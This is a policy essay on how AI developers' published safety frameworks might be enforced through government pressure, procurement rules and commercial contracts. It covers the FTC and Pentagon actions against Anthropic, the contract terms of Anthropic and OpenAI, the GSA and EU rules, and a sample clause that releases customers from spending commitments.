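The FTC began an investigation in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' October report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

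A government can investigate a developer it favors. The FTC investigated OpenAI as well as Anthropic, even though OpenAI had taken over Anthropic's classified work and was on better terms with the Pentagon. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

For a first deception, the FTC can usually only order a company to stop. It can fine the company later for disobeying the order, and such orders often last 20 years. If the FTC ordered a developer to keep its published safety promises, a later breach could lead to fines, and customers would have an official finding like the one that made ChuoAoyama's clients leave in Japan. A developer could still respond by promising less.

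Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that governments may treat it less favourably than its competitors, which had already happened. A shareholder who takes the warning seriously might want Anthropic to avoid quarrels with officials, including over restrictions like the ones it kept in February.

### Importance or political favour

If a company's importance protected it, the government should have been gentlest with Anthropic, whose model it relied on most in February. If political favour mattered more, it should have been gentlest with companies that gave officials what they wanted. The main cases look like this:

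| Case | Did the US government depend on the developer? | Was the developer doing what officials wanted? | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, July 2025 | Hardly | Mostly | Signed a Pentagon contract, and a civilian deal in September |
| xAI, January 2026 | Not much | Yes | Announced wider military use |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Heavily | No | Blacklisted it, with six months to leave |
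| Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes | Disputed | Blocked its newest models for up to three weeks |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Yes, on OpenAI | Mixed | Began a consumer protection investigation |

Anthropic's importance to the government clearly didn't save it from punishment, but it does seem to have affected how the government punished it. The Pentagon gave itself months to stop using Claude and kept using it in a war, and the government restored Mythos and Fable within weeks.

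Other parts of the government hardly punished Anthropic, and agencies that find a model useful have little reason to join another agency's dispute. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos while the Pentagon called its maker a security risk. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July, and that the Energy Department's top IT official said "everybody wants" it. In September, Anthropic extended an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1 per user (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

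Political favour better explains whom the government chose to punish. Lutnick told Axios in September why he now trusted Amodei: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) adds that personality differences had worsened the quarrel, and that Anthropic had given a co-founder, Tom Brown, a bigger role in dealing with the White House. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance".

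But favour in the sense of personal friendship doesn't fit all the cases. xAI won its Pentagon contract less than six weeks after its owner, Elon Musk, fell out with Trump in public. The best guess is that a developer gets into trouble when it refuses something that a powerful official badly wants. xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work a few days before Anthropic refused them. The D.C. Circuit's explanation, that the Pentagon punished Anthropic over a contract term, also fits. Five cases can't settle the matter, though, especially as the companies differ in many other ways.

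Promises that limit what the government itself can do are most at risk, because the official who would have to forgive the developer is also the customer it has annoyed. Business customers are poor enforcers of promises about hacking, biological weapons or theft by foreign spies, but a government has reason to enforce them because it is responsible for the strangers who would get hurt. In June, the US government insisted on safeguards of roughly this kind and got its way within hours.

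A developer can't easily plan around that, though, because the government acted in June without a published standard and had punished the same company three months earlier for being too strict. A developer that wants to avoid punishment may therefore gain more from finding out what officials currently want than from keeping its promises to the public.

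## Writing safety requirements into contracts

Before a customer signs with an AI developer, it can choose among several that want its business, so it can ask for safety terms as well as a discount. A good contract lets the customer keep some of that bargaining power once it is locked in.

A contract can also make a safety promise enforceable. If a developer drops a safeguard that it promised only in a published framework, a customer usually has no claim of its own. If the promise is also in their contract, the customer can use the contract's remedies, such as compensation or the right to stop paying.

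### What the standard terms leave out

Most businesses accept a developer's standard terms without negotiating, and the terms of the two leading developers leave out their safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* list the documents that belong to the contract, including its usage policy, data terms and prices. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, isn't on the list, and another clause makes the listed documents the "entire understanding" between the two sides. A customer that chose Anthropic for its safety framework would therefore struggle to argue that the framework was part of the deal. Anthropic also promises in its *Trust & Compliance Center* to email customers about changes to five documents, but the framework isn't one of them.

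Anthropic guarantees that performing the contract won't violate any of its "corporate rules". The phrase probably refers to documents such as the company's charter and bylaws, though a customer could argue that it also covers the safety framework.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement makes three sets of policies binding, but not the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI Business Terms*, from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, shows that the January 2026 version keeps the 12-month liability cap and the customer's right to leave if OpenAI cuts back a service. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, don't mention the framework.

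These are the main terms, with OpenAI's taken from the May 2025 version:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer change the terms? | Yes, 30 days after posting the change | Yes, with 30 days' notice of important changes, but not for order forms already signed |
| When may the customer end the contract? | At any time | After a serious breach that OpenAI doesn't fix, or if OpenAI significantly cuts functionality or security |
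| How much can the customer recover? | Up to 12 months' fees | Up to 12 months' fees, but no limit for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Who settles disputes? | An arbitrator | An arbitrator |

Google sells its Gemini models to businesses mainly through its cloud, whose standard terms have long had a similar cap of 12 months' fees. Those terms have also let customers leave at any time.

Even a customer that proved a breach might not recover much. Anthropic's terms exclude the cost of buying a substitute, which is a large part of what a customer loses by switching. Arbitration is also normally private, so a customer could win without producing a public finding like the one that led ChuoAoyama's clients to leave.

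The closest thing to a safety term in OpenAI's agreement lets customers leave if OpenAI significantly weakens the security of its services. They have only five business days after the change to do so. Dropping a safeguard against biological weapons probably wouldn't count, because the service could remain just as secure for customers without it. Customers can also ask once a year for an independent auditor's report on OpenAI's security. OpenAI therefore already accepts outside checks and a right to leave for its security promises, and could in principle offer the same for its safety framework.

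Another clause may help explain why companies rarely say publicly that they left over safety. OpenAI's agreement forbids either side from making any public statement about their relationship without the other's written permission. A customer that moved half its work to a rival over a broken safety promise would need OpenAI's permission to say so publicly. The ban seems to end with the contract, but by then the news may be old. Anthropic's standard terms contain no similar ban.

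### What the US government obtained

A large enough buyer can get much better terms. On 30 April 2026, GSA approved a version of OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies, with several changes in the government's favour:

- OpenAI can't make an important change to the agreement unless both sides sign it.
- It can't significantly reduce the service without the government's consent.
- If it discontinues a service, it refunds the unused fees.
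- The five days for leaving over weaker security start when the government learns of the change.
- Federal contract law replaces arbitration.

The government also limited OpenAI's power to enforce its own rules. Under the standard agreement, OpenAI can suspend a customer that breaks its usage policies, but the federal version requires it to take such a case through the government's disputes process and keep supplying the service in the meantime.

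The binding policies are the same three as in the standard agreement, so the safety framework isn't one of them. The government had enough bargaining power to rewrite a frontier developer's contract, and used it mainly to protect its own access.

### What governments ask for when they buy AI

Two memoranda from the White House budget office set the general rules for US agencies. The first, M-25-22 of April 2025, is meant to stop agencies from depending on a single AI supplier. Under it, agencies are to plan for moving data and models elsewhere and to ask for clear prices. Contracts for high-impact uses, such as decisions about benefits, should also let agencies meet federal requirements on testing and monitoring.

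The second, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out an executive order against "woke AI". It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. If a developer breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the developer for the cost of removing the model. This remedy, which the US government has already accepted for political neutrality, is close to what a buyer would need to enforce a safety framework, because it makes the developer pay part of the buyer's switching cost.

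GSA then proposed its own clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026 for use in every contract for AI capabilities. The clause would have required an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use the AI system, as quoted in ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), an advocacy group's letter of objection. It would also have overridden sellers' commercial terms on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), a law firm's note to contractors. Those terms would presumably have included a developer's ban on using its model for mass surveillance.

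After contractors and others objected, GSA delayed the clause and gave them until 3 April to comment (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). The revised version of 17 June applies only to large language models and covers data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). GSA dropped the licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The new version also requires the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it ends a contract for breach. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

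Suppliers who object together can change what even the largest buyer asks for. In this case they removed a term that would have weakened their usage restrictions, but they could use the same influence against a term requiring stronger safeguards.

The European Commission offers public buyers voluntary model clauses, last updated in March 2025. There is a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, document how the system works, allow human oversight and accept audits. These clauses address safety more directly than any American rule does, but they concern the system the public body is buying. A town that used them to buy software for sorting benefit claims would learn little about how the developer of the underlying model guards its weights.

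| Rule | Status | Main demand | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | In force | Less dependence on one supplier | Makes it easier to leave, and supports testing of high-impact uses |
| M-26-04 | In force | Truthful and politically neutral answers | Little on severe risks |
| GSA clause, March 2026 | Replaced | Broad licence to use the system | Fewer restrictions |
| GSA clause, June 2026 | Proposed | Protection of government data | Mostly data security |
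| Pentagon wording, January 2026 | Adopted | "Any lawful use" | Fewer restrictions |
| European Commission clauses | Voluntary | Risk management, oversight and audits | More safety in the system bought |

Of these buyers, only the Pentagon is known to have punished a developer severely over a contract term. It punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two restrictions.

### Laws that make switching cheaper

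A legal right to switch would help every customer, including those too small to negotiate one. The EU's Data Act comes closest to providing this. Its switching rules took effect in September 2025. Cloud providers must let customers leave on no more than two months' notice, and from January 2027 they can't charge for the switch. Their contracts must allow customers to take their data and digital assets with them (Mondaq, *The EU Data Act*). American companies that serve EU customers have to comply even if they have no office there, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The Commission has also drafted standard clauses for cloud contracts, which aren't binding and are aimed particularly at smaller companies (Henning, *EU Data Act*).

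Lawmakers wrote these rules with cloud computing in mind, and the EU Data Act doesn't name AI models. The rules may well cover models that developers host and customers use over the internet, and the French developer Mistral acts as if they do. Its terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *EU Data Act Switching and Deletion Rights*, give EU customers switching and deletion rights for products on Mistral's own servers, but only under contracts made since 12 September 2025. Mistral later added a list of the data and assets that customers can export, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Additional Product Terms* (2026).

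Until January 2027, Mistral may charge a customer €1,000 to switch to another provider, plus €180 for each hour its staff spend helping, according to ConductAtlas' *EU Data Act Switching Fees*. A switch that takes 20 hours of staff time would incur €4,600 in fees. Switching cost $1.5 million in the customer-service example from the first section, so ending Mistral's fee would save such a customer well under 1% of the total. The customer would still have to rewrite its prompts, although the Data Act lets it take its files.

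The Act also does little about minimum spending commitments. Its ban on switching charges doesn't cover penalties for ending a contract early, so a customer could move its data for free and still owe the old supplier two more years of payments.

The Commission's move against the big clouds would reach AI developers even less directly. In 2026 it said that Amazon and Microsoft should be designated as gatekeepers for their cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, CIO Dive reports. Gatekeepers must let users take their data elsewhere and can't make it unreasonably hard to cancel. These duties would bind Amazon and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A customer that moved from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's could keep using OpenAI's models, which both now sell, so the switch would hardly affect OpenAI. The rules would help more if a customer's data were stuck on a cloud that didn't offer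 the safer model.

### A sample clause

Since neither the standard terms nor the law does much, a buyer that wants an enforceable safety promise has to write one. Suppose a company commits to spend $10 million a year with a developer for three years. TechRadar's *OpenAI will now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'* describes commitments of one, two and three years, so the term is realistic. The clause below is only an illustration, and a lawyer would need to make it much longer:

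> 1. The developer will follow version 4 of its safety framework, attached to this order form, when it develops, secures and sells its models.
> 2. The developer will tell the customer at least 30 days before it weakens the framework. Weakening means removing a commitment, applying a safeguard only at a higher level of risk, or making a required safeguard optional.
> 3. Once a year, the developer will give the customer an independent assessor's report on whether it has followed the attached version.
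> 4. The customer may leave within 180 days if the developer weakens the framework, or if the assessor finds a serious breach that the developer doesn't fix within 30 days. The customer then owes no minimum spend for the time after it leaves.

Parts of this already exist in contracts. OpenAI's agreement lets customers leave if security weakens and provides for a yearly audit report. In its *Additional Terms* (2025), Mistral AI promises to tell customers about substantial changes to documents that the AI Act requires. It also lets a customer who would be harmed by new terms keep the old ones for up to 12 months. The best place for a safety clause in OpenAI's agreement is the order form, because it overrides the other documents if they conflict. No contract that ties payment to a whole safety framework seems to have become public, though such contracts are usually confidential.

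If the developer breaks its promise at the end of the first year, the clause releases $20 million. To see what this does to the customer's threat to leave, suppose that moving costs $3 million and that a safer rival's model is equally good and costs the same. Without the clause, the customer would have to pay the rival and still owe its old supplier $20 million. Over the two remaining years, it would leave only if

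*v* × 2 > 3 + 20

The safety difference *v* would have to be worth more than $11.5 million a year, which is more than the customer pays for the model. The clause removes the 20, so *v* would have to be worth only $1.5 million a year.

The clause can also give a customer a reason to act even if the customer places no value on safety. According to Ramp, the average price of a token fell by about 40% between March and late summer 2026. If prices fell that much after our customer signed, it could buy the remaining two years of work elsewhere for $12 million instead of $20 million, saving $5 million after paying $3 million to move. Its current developer might have to offer the lower price to keep the customer.

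This also means that customers will look for excuses to get out of bad deals. A developer would reasonably worry that when prices fall, a buyer will use biosecurity as a pretext to end its contract. The sample clause therefore requires a serious breach and gives the developer time to fix it.

How much the clause costs a developer depends on how likely it is to break its promise. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that it will have to release the customer after a year, it expects to lose at most $0.4 million in committed revenue. At 30%, it expects to lose up to $6 million. A developer that means to keep its promises can therefore offer the clause cheaply, and one that refuses at any price may be telling its customers something. (It may also just have careful lawyers.)

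A single contract like this puts much more at stake than a fine under California's law. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. If contracts covering a quarter of that had included such a clause, weakening the framework would have put up to $2.7 billion at risk.

### How the clause could fail

The most obvious weakness is that the framework itself may be vague. If it promises "appropriate" safeguards and lets the developer's leaders decide what is appropriate, they can weaken the safeguards without changing the text, and the customer can't show that the framework was weakened. OpenAI's exception for rivals' conduct causes a similar problem. A buyer could require a few things that are easy to check, such as an outside test before every release, but these aren't always the promises that matter most.

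Customers may also struggle to prove that a developer skipped a test, since the developer holds the evidence. The clause therefore relies on an assessor. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a strong independent audit works however locked in the buyer is, but they also warn that an audit can become a ritual when the auditor and the company both gain from looking rigorous. The clause could make that more likely, because a developer has a strong reason to choose a lenient assessor if a bad report releases hundreds of millions of dollars. Bond issuers similarly stopped hiring S&P when its ratings were too strict for them. Customers should therefore have a say in choosing the assessor, and preferably pay part of the bill.

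The customer may also have no safer developer to switch to. In that case, releasing it from the contract saves it money at best and doesn't restore the safeguard. A price cut would work better. The contract could reduce the price by 25% until the developer restores the safeguard, which in our example would cost the developer $2.5 million a year without the customer having to switch. Broadcom's deal with Anthropic similarly raises the interest rate on debt issued during a breach.

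Many buyers couldn't get such a clause or wouldn't gain much from it. OpenAI's agreement cancels any terms a customer adds in a purchase order, and a customer can't change Anthropic's agreement without Anthropic's signature, which a small company is unlikely to get. Customers who pay by use have no minimum spend to be released from, though notice and the assessor's report would still be useful to them. Companies that buy Claude through Amazon or Google may have their spending commitment with the cloud company, which would then have to agree to a penalty for something Anthropic did.

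But the clause wouldn't have to be common to work. A small group of businesses provides most of a developer's revenue, so the developer would risk losing a lot of revenue by weakening its framework even if only a few hundred of its largest customers had the clause. Small customers would benefit too, because the same framework applies to everyone.

### Buying together

Buyers too small to negotiate alone could do so as a group. Two hundred companies that each spend $0.5 million a year would together spend $100 million, ten times as much as the customer in our example. They could also share the cost of an assessor. If a thorough review costs $2 million and is worth $50,000 to each company, no single company would pay for it, but it would be worth $10 million to the group and cost each member $10,000. Some would still be tempted to let the others pay, since a better-behaved developer helps them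 either way.

Groups like this need to take some care with competition law, particularly if the members are rivals or agree to boycott a developer. A shared template clause that each company can use or ignore is less risky than a joint threat to leave.

Governments are the most natural buyers to bargain as a group. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* says GSA "leverages government-wide purchasing power", and the terms GSA got from OpenAI show that this works. But buyers bargain for what they want, and the US government has mostly asked for access and fewer restrictions. European governments might ask for more safety if they bought together, though they would first have to agree on terms and would risk a dispute with the US government.

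Insurers could put pressure on AI developers through the developers' customers. In the nineteenth century, American insurers inspected steam boilers before covering them, and an insurer today could charge companies less if their AI supplier accepts a safety clause. An insurer that pays claims from people harmed by a company's chatbot has a direct interest in how the chatbot behaves. It has much less interest in the developer's safeguards against biological weapons, because victims of an attack would be very unlikely to sue a bank that used the same model to summarise loans. Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies, which protects the insurers but does not make AI safer.

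Banks are probably the most practical place to start. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and insurers to have audit and exit rights in their contracts with important technology suppliers, and they can audit those suppliers jointly. A group that already audits a developer's security could ask the same assessor to check whether the developer follows its safety framework, at little extra cost. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed that developers listen to banks, though in that case the banks wanted Anthropic to keep less of their data. Banks would need a reason to ask for stronger safeguards against catastrophes, and a clause that saves them money after a breach could provide one.
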